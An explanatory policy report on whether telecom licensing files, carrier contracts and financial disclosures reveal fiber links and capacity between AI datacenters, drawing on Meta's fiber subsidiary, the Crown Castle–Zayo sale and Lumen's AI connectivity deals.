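# Telecom carrier records and regulatory filings as evidence of capacity between AI datacenters

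## Links between AI datacenters and the records they leave

An AI datacenter is a building or campus filled with specialized chips that train and run AI models. Training a large model is a single computation spread over many thousands of chips that continually exchange results, and for years developers kept all of those chips on one site. Two or more sites can now train a model together if enough optical fiber connects them. Carriers, the companies that build and sell long-distance fiber, produce license applications, sales contracts, network maps and regulatory filings. An outsider may be able to learn from these records which datacenters are connected and how much data each connection can carry.

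Links between datacenters matter because proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict large concentrations of chips. The simplest rule caps the size of a single site, but it fails if an operator can build five permitted sites and join them. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), counts chips as one cluster when the bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gb/s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a physical limit on bandwidth, in which switches hold the connection out of a group of chips to around 1 Mb/s, compared with a normal 400 Gb/s, and make the group useless for large training runs. Inspectors would have to enter the datacenter to check the switches, but not to read a carrier's records.

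An operator may want such links even if it is not evading anything. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed training" only for one developer using several distant sites, as opposed to volunteers pooling their machines, and they expect power shortages to make it more common. They list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models already trained this way, though neither company has published the distances. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft says it is connecting its new AI datacenters in those two places because the availability of land and power now makes it necessary to spread the work over several sites.

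### The layers of a link

The lowest layer of a link is the route, the path over the ground. Long-distance routes tend to follow highways, railroads and old pipelines. Each route has at least one cable, a sheath around many strands of glass; 288 strands is a common size. Two strands make a fiber pair, usually one for each direction. Each pair carries many wavelengths, colors of light that share the glass without interfering, and each wavelength is a channel with its own data rate. The customer uses a circuit, a connection from a port at one site to a port at another, at a stated rate. A circuit may fill a wavelength or only part of one, and it may cross several cables with different owners, so knowing its two ends is not enough to determine its path.

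Fiber length is measured in several units, which differ by large factors. Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) survey for the end of 1996, gives the example of two cables that run side by side for 100 miles, each containing 10 fibers. They amount to 100 route miles, 200 sheath miles (miles of cable) and 2,000 fiber miles (miles of single strand). If a company announces its "miles of fiber" without naming the unit, readers learn very little about how far its network extends.

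The capacity of a link is a product of three numbers:

capacity = fiber pairs × wavelengths per pair × data rate per wavelength

*Are All These New Undersea Cables Really Giving Us Faster Internet?* (Kreifeldt, 2019) calculates the capacity of FASTER, a cable across the Pacific, by multiplying six fiber pairs by 100 wavelengths per pair and 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) per wavelength. The result is 60,000 Gbps, or 60 terabits per second (Tbps). For a modern link on land, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) assumes 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, or 51.2 Tbps per pair. Its target between neighboring sites is 6 petabits per second, or 6,000 Tbps, which would take 117 pairs, rounded in the article to about 120. Those 120 pairs contain 240 strands, which would fit inside a single 288-strand cable.

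Only the number of fiber pairs is fixed once the cable is buried. The other two factors depend on the equipment at the ends of the fiber and at the amplifier stations between them, which owners replace far more often than they lay new cable. In 1996, Kraushaar cited terminals that sent 1.76 Gbps over a pair, triple the capacity of earlier systems. Epoch AI assumes that a pair today can carry about 29,000 times as much as those 1996 terminals sent.

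The telecom trade distinguishes lit capacity, which is what the installed equipment can carry now, from potential capacity, which is what the cable could carry with the best equipment on every fiber pair. Burdette (2025), in *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*, notes that new terminals on land raised the potential capacity of undersea cables laid in the early 2000s, with no change to the cables. Buying and installing such equipment can take several months. The percentage of a cable that is lit is a poor guide to how much it carries, since a new cable at 5 percent may carry ten times the traffic of an old one at 100 percent. A record of the fiber count therefore gives a rough upper limit on capacity, which rises as technology improves, while a record of lit capacity is reliable only for the date it was made.

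### How much capacity joint training needs

Epoch AI's scenario is the most detailed public account of what joining many large sites would take. It places datacenters beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring of 4,800 km of fiber. Together the datacenters draw 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, over 100 days. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI cites for comparison, has 2 trillion.

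The sites use data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. Each site then works out how every parameter should change, and the sites combine these corrections, called gradients, before the next batch begins. If the sites are connected in a ring, the data that must pass between neighbors for each batch is about the size of the whole model, which is 1.15 petabits for 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each.

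The time allowed for this comes from the training schedule. The authors assume 2,000 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) in batches of 1.1 billion, because larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. That makes about 1.8 million batches, and fitting them into 100 days leaves just under 5 seconds for each. They then allow synchronization to add at most 5 percent, or 250 milliseconds. Light in glass needs 5 microseconds per kilometer and so takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, which leaves some 226 for sending the data:

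required rate = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (time allowed − travel time)

With these numbers, the answer is about 5.1 Pbps. At the paper's choice of 6 Pbps, the exchange takes roughly 220 milliseconds. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 Tbps, a thirtieth of 6 Pbps.

The capacity needed depends almost entirely on the size of the model and the delay the developer will tolerate, and hardly at all on distance. The estimate of 120 fiber pairs is for a deliberately hard case, a single pure training run with no overlap between computing and communicating. If the developer accepts an exchange as long as the computation itself, so that training takes twice as long, the formula gives about 230 Tbps, which five fiber pairs can carry. With the original 250 milliseconds, a model the size of Behemoth would need three pairs. The 120 pairs would be a comfortable design for a giant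 run, but a link with far fewer could still join two sites for training.

Cost would not prevent companies from building such a network either. Epoch AI estimates that the installed fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the datacenters and another $150 billion for the racks of chips inside them. It still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power, because a network adds points of failure and requires permits in many states.

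In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with a tiny fraction of this bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) gives the rate as 2–5 Gbps, which datacenters' existing internet connections can provide. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), describes a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The method divides the parameters into 24 fragments. At each step, a group sends only one fragment to a central program, which merges the versions and returns the result while the chips continue computing. A fragment of a 12-billion-parameter model holds around 500 million parameters, or 8 gigabits at 16 bits each, and takes 1.6 seconds to cross a 5 Gbps link.

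The experiment used eight such groups: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. They ran about as fast as eight groups in one building. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious large-scale effort would reserve bandwidth in advance. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the conventional method needed 198 Gbps and the new method needed 0.84 Gbps.

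How well this carries over to the largest models is unsettled. The 12-billion-parameter model is 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's scenario. The paper reports no loss of quality at 9 billion parameters, the largest size at which it compared quality. For the original DiLoCo method, however, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the required data rate grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 72-trillion-parameter model would need 12–30 Tbps, which is less than one modern fiber pair carries, though this extrapolates from a much smaller experiment. Methods that need such low data rates weaken capacity as evidence of joint training.

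### Four ways to obtain a link

An operator that wants to connect two sites can buy a connectivity service, lease dark fiber, lay its own cable or use a research network. The choice determines which outsiders know about the link and how much they know.

| Source of the link | What the operator gets | Who sets the lit capacity | What an outside company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit service from a carrier | A circuit or wavelength at an agreed rate | The carrier, under the contract | Endpoints, rate and customer |
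| Dark fiber, by lease or IRU | Particular strands on a particular route | The customer | Endpoints, route and strand count |
| Self-built cable | The whole cable | The owner | What contractors and permit offices need to know |
| Research network | Capacity or strands on a network for universities and laboratories | The network, or a member with its own equipment | Much the same as a carrier would |

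The capacity of dark fiber is hard to measure. Dark fiber is installed glass with no carrier equipment sending light through it. The customer attaches its own equipment and can replace it later without asking the fiber's owner. National Law Review's *Enterprise Customers and Dark Fiber* explains that the customer legally obtains a facility, not a service. An ordinary lease runs for up to five years, often with options to renew. The longer alternative, an indefeasible right of use (IRU), typically lasts as long as the fiber is expected to remain useful, at least 20 years.

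Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is an IRU Really an IRU* (2013) traces IRUs to carriers that could not afford a share in building an undersea cable and instead bought the use of dark fiber in it, without ownership. IRUs later spread to land, where even public bodies now offer them. ICN, a network run by the state of Illinois, advertises more than 1,000 miles of dark fiber. According to ICN's *Dark Fiber*, a buyer can get a 20-year IRU for one upfront payment plus a yearly maintenance charge, or pay monthly for at least three years.

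Some long-distance carriers in Kraushaar's survey counted fiber as their own when they held it from electric utilities under long leases or rights of use. Kraushaar kept those entries because the survey did not cover the utilities, so the same strands would not be counted twice. That is sensible for a national total, but someone trying to find out whose equipment sits at the end of a given strand cannot assume that a carrier owns the fiber it reports as owned.

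Spare strands are common because fiber costs much less than burying the cable. Epoch AI estimates that burial costs about $53,000 per kilometer, while 120 fiber pairs and their casing add $6,700. A company that has paid for the trench has good reason to install more strands than it needs and wait to buy terminals until it has customers.

A self-built cable involves no carrier unless its owner buys the right to run it through someone else's ducts. The offices that grant permission to dig have records of the cable, and sometimes a telecom regulator does too. Research networks matter less, but they already connect institutions across whole countries, as Internet2 does in the United States, and rules written for commercial carriers may not cover them.

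### The claim that fiber is easy to track

Some writers on AI policy think the fiber between datacenters helps governments track AI developers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that training across several sites will not hide a developer. It relies mainly on two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider the fears overstated because only around a dozen companies own datacenters able to supply enough computing power, and a government can follow their chip purchases. The article adds that even if someone made every site small enough to escape notice, connecting them would take huge amounts of cable, and so "large construction projects that would also be easy to track."

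Epoch AI's December 2025 article similarly assumes that computing power is easy to track when it sits in large datacenters on a dedicated fiber network. Neither piece names a record that a government would search to find the fiber.

Connecting distant sites requires a construction project only if the fiber is not there yet. Epoch AI's ring, built from scratch, would need 4,800 km of trench and would certainly be visible. But Kryś and colleagues point to analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could synchronize distant sites over the unused ("dark") fiber already lying across the United States. Microsoft has done something close to this. Part of the dedicated network for its AI sites is new, and part is fiber that it acquired years ago and repurposed. Someone watching for trenches would not have noticed the older fiber becoming a link between AI datacenters. Transformer also cautions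 that reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores, needs fewer exchanges between chips and may not require big fiber projects.

The other part is that someone can recognize that a link connects AI datacenters. Where no one digs, this depends on documents, of which there are four main kinds.

A license is a government's permission to build or operate a network, and its file contains what the applicant had to disclose about itself and its plans. Contracts record the sale of a service or of fiber strands, and the public usually learns of them from press releases or listed companies' mandatory disclosures to investors. Maps show where cables run. Carriers draw some for their customers, and researchers piece others together from scattered documents. Regulator-held data is information that carriers give to a telecom authority, which keeps some or all of it confidential.

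The usefulness of any such record depends on whether it shows the link's endpoints, route, number of fibers, lit capacity, user and date. It also depends on who has to file the record and who may read it.

A record can include accurate details about a fiber link and still not show that it connects two AI datacenters. ICN's standard prices apply to fiber between its own points of presence, the places where customers and other networks connect to it. A contract on those terms would identify two network hubs, but the last few miles to a datacenter could belong to another company and appear in another file. The record may also name a subsidiary or reseller instead of the company that uses the strands. Dates matter because fiber covered by an indefeasible right of use (IRU) signed fifteen years ago for telephone traffic may now carry gradients from AI training without a new contract.

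Filing rules usually apply to legal categories such as "carrier", so a company that lays cable only for its own use may not have to file anything. A complete filing may be enough for a regulator to tell whether datacenters are connected, but if the filing is confidential, it may be useless to a foreign government that wants to check whether a treaty partner has connected its datacenters.

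## Meta's fiber subsidiary and what US licensing files say

Meta (Facebook until October 2021) owns a fiber company called Middle Mile Infrastructure, LLC. In a 2019 post, *Building backbone network infrastructure*, the company announced two new long-haul routes to directly connect its datacenters in Ohio, Virginia and North Carolina. It planned to reserve part of the fiber for itself and sell the excess to other networks through the subsidiary, which would operate as a wholesaler "or, where necessary, as a telecommunications carrier," a role subject to US licensing duties.

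Facebook was fairly open about where the cable would go. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook Will Begin Selling Wholesale Fiber Capacity* (2019) describes a route between Ashburn, Virginia, and New Albany, Ohio, with 275 miles of it in West Virginia. According to Inside Telecom's *Facebook lays fiber across the state of Indiana*, the subsidiary then laid 77 miles along Interstate 70 from the Ohio border to Indianapolis. Facebook planned another 85 miles to the Illinois line with Zayo, a large fiber carrier. The Indiana fiber was meant to connect datacenters in Iowa and Nebraska to the eastern ones. Neither article gives a fiber count or a data rate, but together they identify endpoints, a highway and several counties. This makes them useful for checking the licensing files, which cover the same company in the same years.

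Facebook built these links before the boom in AI datacenters to carry its users' photos and video. US licensing law does not distinguish between that traffic and the gradients exchanged during AI training, so a company linking AI sites today would have to file the same kind of paperwork.

### Federal authority without an application

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a carrier to get a certificate from the FCC before it builds, acquires or operates an interstate line. Individual applications would have created a federal file on every such cable, but in 1999 the FCC granted all domestic carriers a blanket certificate. According to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), the agency did this to encourage competition by letting carriers build lines "without filing an application."

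The resulting rule, 47 CFR 63.01, authorizes anyone who would be a domestic interstate common carrier to serve any point in the country and to build or operate any domestic line, as long as it has the necessary radio licenses, which a buried cable does not require. The rule also covers lines that a carrier buys or leases. The FCC adds that its rules include no process for a first application for domestic authority, so a carrier could not file one voluntarily. The European Union's general authorization rests on a similar idea.

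Middle Mile Infrastructure could therefore lay fiber from Ohio to Virginia without asking the FCC to approve the route. The one small exception is that carriers must comply with the FCC's environmental rules before starting construction that may significantly affect the environment, according to the text of the rule in FindLaw's *Authority for all domestic common carriers*. That might put a document about a particular stretch of cable on file, but only for such projects. The FCC also runs mandatory data collections, which are separate from permission to build.

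Section 214 never applied to private networks, so they don't need even blanket authority. The Act defines a carrier as someone "engaged as a common carrier for hire," and a company that moves only its own data between its own buildings is not for hire. As the FCC now interprets the section, it also generally does not cover services and facilities that run on the Internet Protocol. If the FCC went back to issuing a certificate for each line, it would learn about carriers' new routes but probably still nothing about a cable that an AI company had laid for itself.

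### The South Dakota file

States kept their own licensing requirements when the FCC dropped its own. On September 1, 2021, Middle Mile Infrastructure applied to South Dakota's Public Utilities Commission for authority to provide interexchange service, meaning long-distance transmission within the state. The commission closed the case 75 days later.

Middle Mile Infrastructure's *Application for the Certificate of Authority for Interexchange Service* consists of answers to 18 fixed questions. The company proposed to sell point-to-point data transmission, including wavelengths, to large businesses and other carriers. These products can connect two datacenters. Asked for a map or a description, "with particularity," of the area it would serve, the company answered that it wanted to serve the entire state and had not yet determined specific routes. It gave no endpoints, number of fibers or data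 rate. Because it had no financial accounts of its own yet, it referred the commission to Facebook's annual report. It also intended to negotiate prices and terms separately with each customer, so the file contains no price list that might show what it offered.

Middle Mile Infrastructure's *First Data Request* (2021) contains seven follow-up questions from the commission's staff and the company's answers. The staff asked for a website, a toll-free number, a tax number and the $250 filing fee, and asked whether the company would offer local service or take deposits. The only question about the network was whether the company would use other carriers' facilities. The company replied that it would combine its own facilities with leased ones, but had not identified whose facilities it would lease and had no agreements in place.

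One outside group, the South Dakota Telecommunications Association, asked to join the case. In its *SDTA Petition to Intervene* (2021), the association, which represents the state's rural telephone companies, worried that a certificate without conditions might let the newcomer compete with its members for voice customers. It withdrew the petition six days later, and nobody in the case asked where the fiber would run.

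Confidentiality does not explain what is missing. The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission's *Individual Report for Docket Number TC21-111* (2021) lists everything in the file. The application's three public exhibits are an organization chart, proof that the company may do business in the state, and biographies of its key staff. The only confidential item is a receipt submitted with the company's letter about the filing fee, so a foreign inspector with full access to the docket would see nothing else that the public cannot.

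The South Dakota Public Utilities Commission unanimously approved the application in its *Order Granting Certificate of Authority* (2021), finding that the company had sufficient technical, financial and managerial capabilities. The only condition bars the company from selling prepaid services, such as calling cards, or taking deposits from retail customers without permission. The commission appears to have used a standard form. The condition suits a telephone reseller that might disappear with its customers' money better than a Facebook subsidiary selling wavelengths, and the order states that nobody petitioned to intervene, although the docket contains both the association's petition and its withdrawal.

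### The Tennessee file

Tennessee's licensing process took nearly a year, from June 2021 to June 2022, and its staff came a little closer to asking about cables. Foster (2021), the director of the state commission's utilities division, noticed that the company proposed to combine its own facilities with leased ones, and asked how it would provide service and whether it would have any facilities in Tennessee. The same letter requested a $20,000 bond, a certificate of the company's existence, and either a statement that Facebook would pay for the operation or three years of audited accounts.

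The Tennessee Public Utility Commission's *Docket 2100072* (2021) lists the filings that followed: a bond, an affidavit about Meta's ownership of the company and a certificate of authorization. None of the seven docket entries is marked confidential, and none is a separate answer about facilities. The company may have addressed this at the May 2022 hearing, where Keith Osborn, its network development manager, testified and took questions from the staff.

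The Tennessee Public Utility Commission's *Initial Order Granting Certificate of Public Convenience and Necessity* (2022) describes the service from Meta's fiber subsidiary as wavelengths and other high-capacity transmission "throughout the State of Tennessee," over a mixture of owned and leased facilities. The order does not show whether the company had any fiber in the state. It is also inconsistent about the type of service, first describing an application for long-distance authority and then approving one for "competing local" service.

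The order also quotes the statute, which requires Tennessee's commission to grant a certificate to a competing provider that shows it will follow the commission's rules and has the managerial, financial and technical ability to provide the service. Neither test depends on the route, which explains why the file is so thin.

### Certificates without cables, and cables without certificates

The company must list the other states where it has authority in each application, so outsiders can compare the lists in the dockets with Facebook's known routes. In September 2021, Middle Mile Infrastructure listed North Carolina, Ohio, Indiana, Georgia, Kentucky and Illinois. The list omitted Virginia and West Virginia, although one of the routes announced in 2019 was to start in Virginia and cross 275 miles of West Virginia. It also omitted New Mexico and Texas, which Facebook had already connected with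 a 200-mile cable that it ranks among the highest-capacity systems in the country.

Neither docket explains these gaps. The four states may not require a certificate from a wholesaler, the company may have kept some of the fiber for its own use, or another firm may hold the authority. Anyone mapping Meta's network from state certificates would have missed what was then one of its most powerful links.

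The list can also overstate the company's network. South Dakota certified the company when it had not chosen a route there and had no lease agreements. A certificate lets a company build later, and a prudent firm will get several before it knows which it needs.

The applications are more informative as a sequence than individually. By the Tennessee hearing, Osborn could add Wyoming, South Dakota, Nevada and Minnesota to the list of certified states, and applications were pending in Arizona and Oklahoma. The company appears to have been preparing to extend its network west. This could give an analyst reason to look for construction permits in those states, but it would be weak evidence that any two sites were connected.

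The files are most useful for showing who owns the company. A county permit might name only "Middle Mile Infrastructure." The South Dakota docket links that name to Facebook through an organization chart, a shared headquarters address in Menlo Park and the parent's accounts. The certificate itself proves that a particular firm may sell certain services in a particular state. It does not show whether the firm has built anything there, between which points or with how many fibers.

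Meta's fiber subsidiary has licensing dockets only because Meta chose to sell spare capacity. The Tennessee statute requires a certificate before a company builds a line "to be operated as a public utility," and a cable that serves only its owner does not readily fit that description. Some states' laws may cover more, but under wording like Tennessee's, the requirement depends on whether the company sells service, regardless of the cable's size. The owner of a 200-mile cable could need a license if it leased out just two strands, but could avoid the filing by leaving them dark. An operator that wanted to avoid attention would lose some leasing revenue, but the loss would be small for a company spending billions on datacenters.

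Meta could also avoid needing its own certificate by using another company's fiber. A Facebook sourcing manager told Inside Telecom that the company prefers to obtain fiber from a partner when suitable fiber already exists. The partner then holds the certificate, and a national carrier's certificate gives almost no geographic information. Zayo, for example, has authority in every state except Alaska, so an analyst can't tell from its authority in Ohio which datacenters it serves there.

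### What companies file when a carrier changes hands

The blanket federal authority does not cover buying a carrier as a company. A buyer needs consent from the FCC, and often from state commissions, so sales produce much more extensive files than construction does. The recent sale of Crown Castle's fiber business to Zayo's owners is an especially favorable test of what these files reveal, because the parties themselves presented the deal as a way to connect datacenters for AI.

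The applicants filed on May 15, 2025, and the FCC approved the transfer eleven months later. According to its notice, *Domestic Section 214 Application Granted for the Transfer of Control* (2026), funds affiliated with the investment firms DigitalBridge and EQT would each hold 45.2 percent of the buyer's equity, with 42.3 and 45 percent of the votes respectively. The notice describes Crown Castle's services only by type, such as transport and dedicated point-to-point connections, and Zayo's customers only by category, including wireless providers, internet and content companies, banks and government agencies. It gives no routes, strand counts or data rates. The applicants promised opportunities in "new and growing AI corridors" but did not identify any.

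Crown Castle's *Joint Application for Approval of a General Rule Transaction*, which the parties to the same deal submitted to Pennsylvania's utility commission, values the business at about $4.25 billion and puts its network at roughly 90,000 route miles across the United States. The combined company would directly reach more than 70,000 buildings and other sites. The parties wrote that Crown Castle's city networks would work with Zayo's long-haul lines "to connect data centers across the country." But when asked which services and territories in Pennsylvania the deal would affect, they answered that they expected no effect.

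Many pages of charts then trace the buyer's ownership through a chain of partnerships and holding companies, with an address and a percentage for each. The form also asks about recent legal violations, and the parties disclosed a $1,000 citation in California over a performance bond and several small fines in Massachusetts for breaking the state's digging law. They gave Pennsylvania's regulators no list of the cables changing hands in Pennsylvania.

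Some states ask for less. In Georgia, the companies' lawyers sent the commission a notification letter about the deal (Blau, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The security agencies that reviewed the Crown Castle application may have learned about routes and customers, but that information would be in their files and not in the public docket. Because the buyer had foreign owners, the FCC referred the application to Team Telecom, the committee of federal agencies that advises it on foreign participation in US telecoms. For international authorizations, applicants send their answers to the committee's standard questions directly to the committee. The FCC approved the domestic transfer on the condition that Zayo keep complying with a 2020 agreement with the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, but its notice does not set out the agreement's terms.

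Zayo's ownership moved again a few weeks later. The FCC's *Domestic Section 214 Application Filed for the Transfer of Control* (2026) describes a plan by SoftBank, a large Japanese technology investor, to buy DigitalBridge and with it joint control of Zayo. The notice traces SoftBank's ownership to Masayoshi Son, who has 13.48 percent of the votes and is the only individual who would hold 10 percent or more of Zayo through SoftBank. Like the earlier filings, it includes no fiber route. According to the FCC's *Notice of Domestic Section 214 Application Granted Subject to Condition* (2026), the approval took effect on July 26, a month after the agency invited comments.

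### New rules on ownership

In January 2026, the FCC changed its filing requirements for nearly every domestic carrier, the first such change in years. FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) requires holders of many kinds of authorization to attest whether a "foreign adversary," such as China, owns or controls them. Those that answer yes must disclose more about that control, as Mondaq's *FCC finalizes broad foreign adversary control reporting rules for FCC regulatees* explains. The requirement extends to carriers that operate under the blanket domestic authority, and the FCC decided to make the attestations public. A carrier that had never sent the agency an application must now file information about its owners, but it does not have to describe its cables.

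In April 2026, the FCC proposed to take blanket authority away from the few companies on its "Covered List" and make them apply individually. The list consists of equipment and services that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Blanket authority is currently so automatic that when the FCC revoked the authority of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries in 2021 and 2022, those companies' affiliates kept their own blanket right to build and operate domestic lines.

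Individual applications would bring back a kind of document that the 1999 rule abolished. The FCC suggested modeling them on the applications for international service, in which a company names every owner of 10 percent or more. It also asked whether the contents should differ, so a commenter could propose adding route maps. Even if the FCC required them, the maps would cover only companies that the US government already distrusts, and an American AI developer linking its own sites would file nothing new.

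The proposal mentions datacenters in one place, as part of a possible ban on interconnection with excluded firms, including at datacenters and points of presence that those firms operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List*, 2026). To comply, a carrier would have to know who runs the building at the far end of each connection, but it could keep that information in its own records unless the FCC also required a report. The proposal was still open in July 2026, when FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the agency to adopt it and extend it to other companies controlled by foreign adversaries.

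Undersea cables are the part of the network where the FCC still licenses each system separately. Under the rules in Federal Register (2025), certain license holders must now report every year on a cable's ownership and operations, and tell the agency once how many entities own or run the terminal equipment that lights the cable. In the same order, the FCC stopped requiring cable operators to report the capacity of their systems.

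## Lumen's contracts with cloud companies

A contract for a fiber link should contain most of what the licensing files lack, because it has to specify the endpoints, route, number of strands, price and delivery date to be enforceable. The public rarely sees these contracts, but publicly traded carriers have to tell investors something about them. Lumen Technologies, a Louisiana company formerly named CenturyLink, is the most useful American example because it sells private links to AI companies on a very large scale and reports on that business every quarter.

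Lumen's product, Private Connectivity Fabric (PCF), is a custom package built mainly from the company's spare fiber and underground ducts. *Lumen Technologies Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 call with investors in which chief executive Kate Johnson described PCF as private interconnects that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) use for training AI models. No licensing file for Meta's fiber subsidiary came close to stating such a purpose. However, Johnson was promoting the product to investors and describing the whole category, so her remark does not establish what any one link carries.

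### The announced deals

Lumen announced the first $5 billion of these deals in August 2024, and the total had reached $8.5 billion by that November. In October 2025 it signed another $1 billion, which it said brought the total to more than $10 billion. By February 2026 the total was nearly $13 billion. *Lumen CEO* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that Lumen signed $700 million more in the third quarter of 2026, for a total of over $13.5 billion.

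These figures are rounded, come from press releases and investor calls, and do not add up exactly. Lightwave's *Lumen further cements its AI networking presence* puts the initial deals at $5.5 billion. It also quotes Johnson as saying that roughly $2.5 billion of new deals came in the last quarter of 2025, but does not make clear whether this includes the $1 billion from October. A list of contracts would resolve these questions, but Lumen publishes only the running total.

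In 2024 Lumen named Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as customers. Lumen (2026) added that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had chosen Lumen to expand Anthropic's fiber network across North America. The word "expand" implies that Anthropic already had such a network. Lumen mentions a "high-capacity, purpose-built network" in the announcement but gives no sites, routes, strand counts or price.

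Other customers remain unnamed. Babu reported that chief financial officer Chris Stansbury told Reuters the October 2025 business came largely from one client, which he did not name. Stansbury also said that neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips, were starting to buy, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen says neoclouds now fuel its enterprise growth*. Outsiders can name five of Lumen's customers but cannot tell how much of the $13.5 billion each accounts for or how many other customers there are.

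### One million fiber miles

Lumen reports that it had deployed 17 million intercity fiber miles by the end of 2025 and plans to reach 47 million by the end of 2028 and about 58 million by 2031. Its most recent deals support the increase from 47 million to 58 million. Its 2026 target was 5 million new fiber miles paid for by signed PCF contracts, and Johnson said Lumen had passed that target more than two months early.

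Epoch AI's hypothetical ring of 240 strands over about 3,000 miles would need roughly 720,000 fiber miles. Lumen's additions in 2026 would be enough for almost seven such rings. A single carrier is therefore installing far more fiber than even a very large training network would need, so a national shortage of fiber is unlikely to prevent anyone from connecting datacenters.

The totals reveal much less about any particular link. Suppose that Lumen announced the sale of one million fiber miles to an AI developer. The number of strands would depend on the length of the route:

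strands = fiber miles ÷ route miles

Three very different networks would fit the same announcement. The capacities below use Epoch AI's figure of 51.2 Tbps for each fiber pair.

| Length of route | Strands along it | Fiber pairs | Capacity if fully lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 10,000 | 5,000 | 256 Pbps |
| 2,000 miles | 500 | 250 | 12.8 Pbps |
| 50,000 miles | 20 | 10 | 0.5 Pbps |

The first network could carry more than forty times the 6 Pbps that Epoch AI wanted between neighboring sites, and the last could carry less than a tenth of that 6 Pbps. Even the last would be enough to train Epoch AI's giant model at two sites if the developer accepted a run twice as long. The customer could also divide the million miles unevenly, with thousands of strands between two campuses and a few pairs everywhere else, so readers couldn't work out the capacity of any one link even if the announcement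 gave the total route length.

Averages for the whole network have the same weakness. Lumen's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) lists over 340,000 route miles. Dividing the 17 million fiber miles by this gives an average of 50 strands per route, but the route figure includes fiber within cities and the fiber figure does not. Lumen also warns that it counts both kinds of mile by internal methods that other companies may not use, and it leases a substantial portion of its fiber from other carriers.

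Contract values are even harder to convert into strands, because digging accounts for much of the cost of a new link. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 million would pay to bury about 170 km of new 240-strand cable. Where ducts already exist, the same amount would buy almost 1,500 km of that cable, excluding the labor of pulling it through. A billion-dollar contract could therefore cover a few new trenches to remote campuses or a national network in existing ducts. These figures include only building costs, while the price a customer pays also includes the carrier's profit and may include decades of maintenance.

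### What the full contract might leave out

An inspector who obtained a complete dark fiber contract would learn the endpoints and the number of strands, but might not find a data rate, because the buyer chooses the equipment. If the buyer of 12 pairs lights ten wavelengths of 100 Gbps on each pair, the link carries 12 Tbps. If it later installs the equipment that Epoch AI assumes, the same pairs carry 614 Tbps under the same contract. On a long route, the buyer also needs space and electricity in the carrier's amplifier stations, so the contract's terms for these may give some hint of the buyer's plans.

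Lumen also sells access to conduit, the underground pipes that protect cables. A contract for an empty duct might not even state the number of fiber strands, because the customer can pull its own cable through the duct. Lumen engineers networks for some dark fiber customers and manages them for others. Where it manages the equipment, it should know the lit capacity, but that information would be in its operating records and not necessarily in the sales contract.

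### What the annual report adds

Lumen's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, is better evidence than its announcements because auditors check the accounts. Customers pay for PCF partly in advance, and Lumen records these payments as deferred revenue, a liability that shrinks as it delivers what it has sold. Deferred revenue grew by $230 million in 2023, $1.8 billion in 2024 and $2.7 billion in 2025. These figures cover advance payments of every kind, but Lumen names PCF payments as a reason its operating cash increased in 2025, so customers are evidently paying billions of dollars for these networks.

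Revenue appears much later. Lumen recognized $116 million from PCF in 2025, Lightwave reported, which is less than 1 percent of the value of the announced deals. The delay is due partly to construction and partly to the accounting for indefeasible rights of use (IRUs), which typically last 20 years at Lumen. If a customer pays $100 million at the start for dark fiber, Lumen treats the payment as rent and recognizes $5 million a year over the term. It also spreads payments for lit capacity over the term, with an adjustment for interest.

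When the deals stood at just over $10 billion, Lumen expected them to produce recurring revenue of $400–500 million a year by the end of 2028, according to Fierce Network. This is consistent with spreading $10 billion over 20 years, which gives $500 million a year. A link can run at full capacity from its first day while adding only a few million dollars to Lumen's revenue, which totaled $12.4 billion in 2025, so AI links are hard to detect from revenue alone.

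Accounting rules require two further disclosures, but only as totals, without a breakdown by customer or route. First, a company must report contracted revenue that it has not yet earned and when it expects to earn it. Second, for dark fiber rentals, which fall under a separate standard for leases, the owner must report the payments it still expects to receive in each coming year. A customer that paid for 20 years in advance would add nothing to that schedule.

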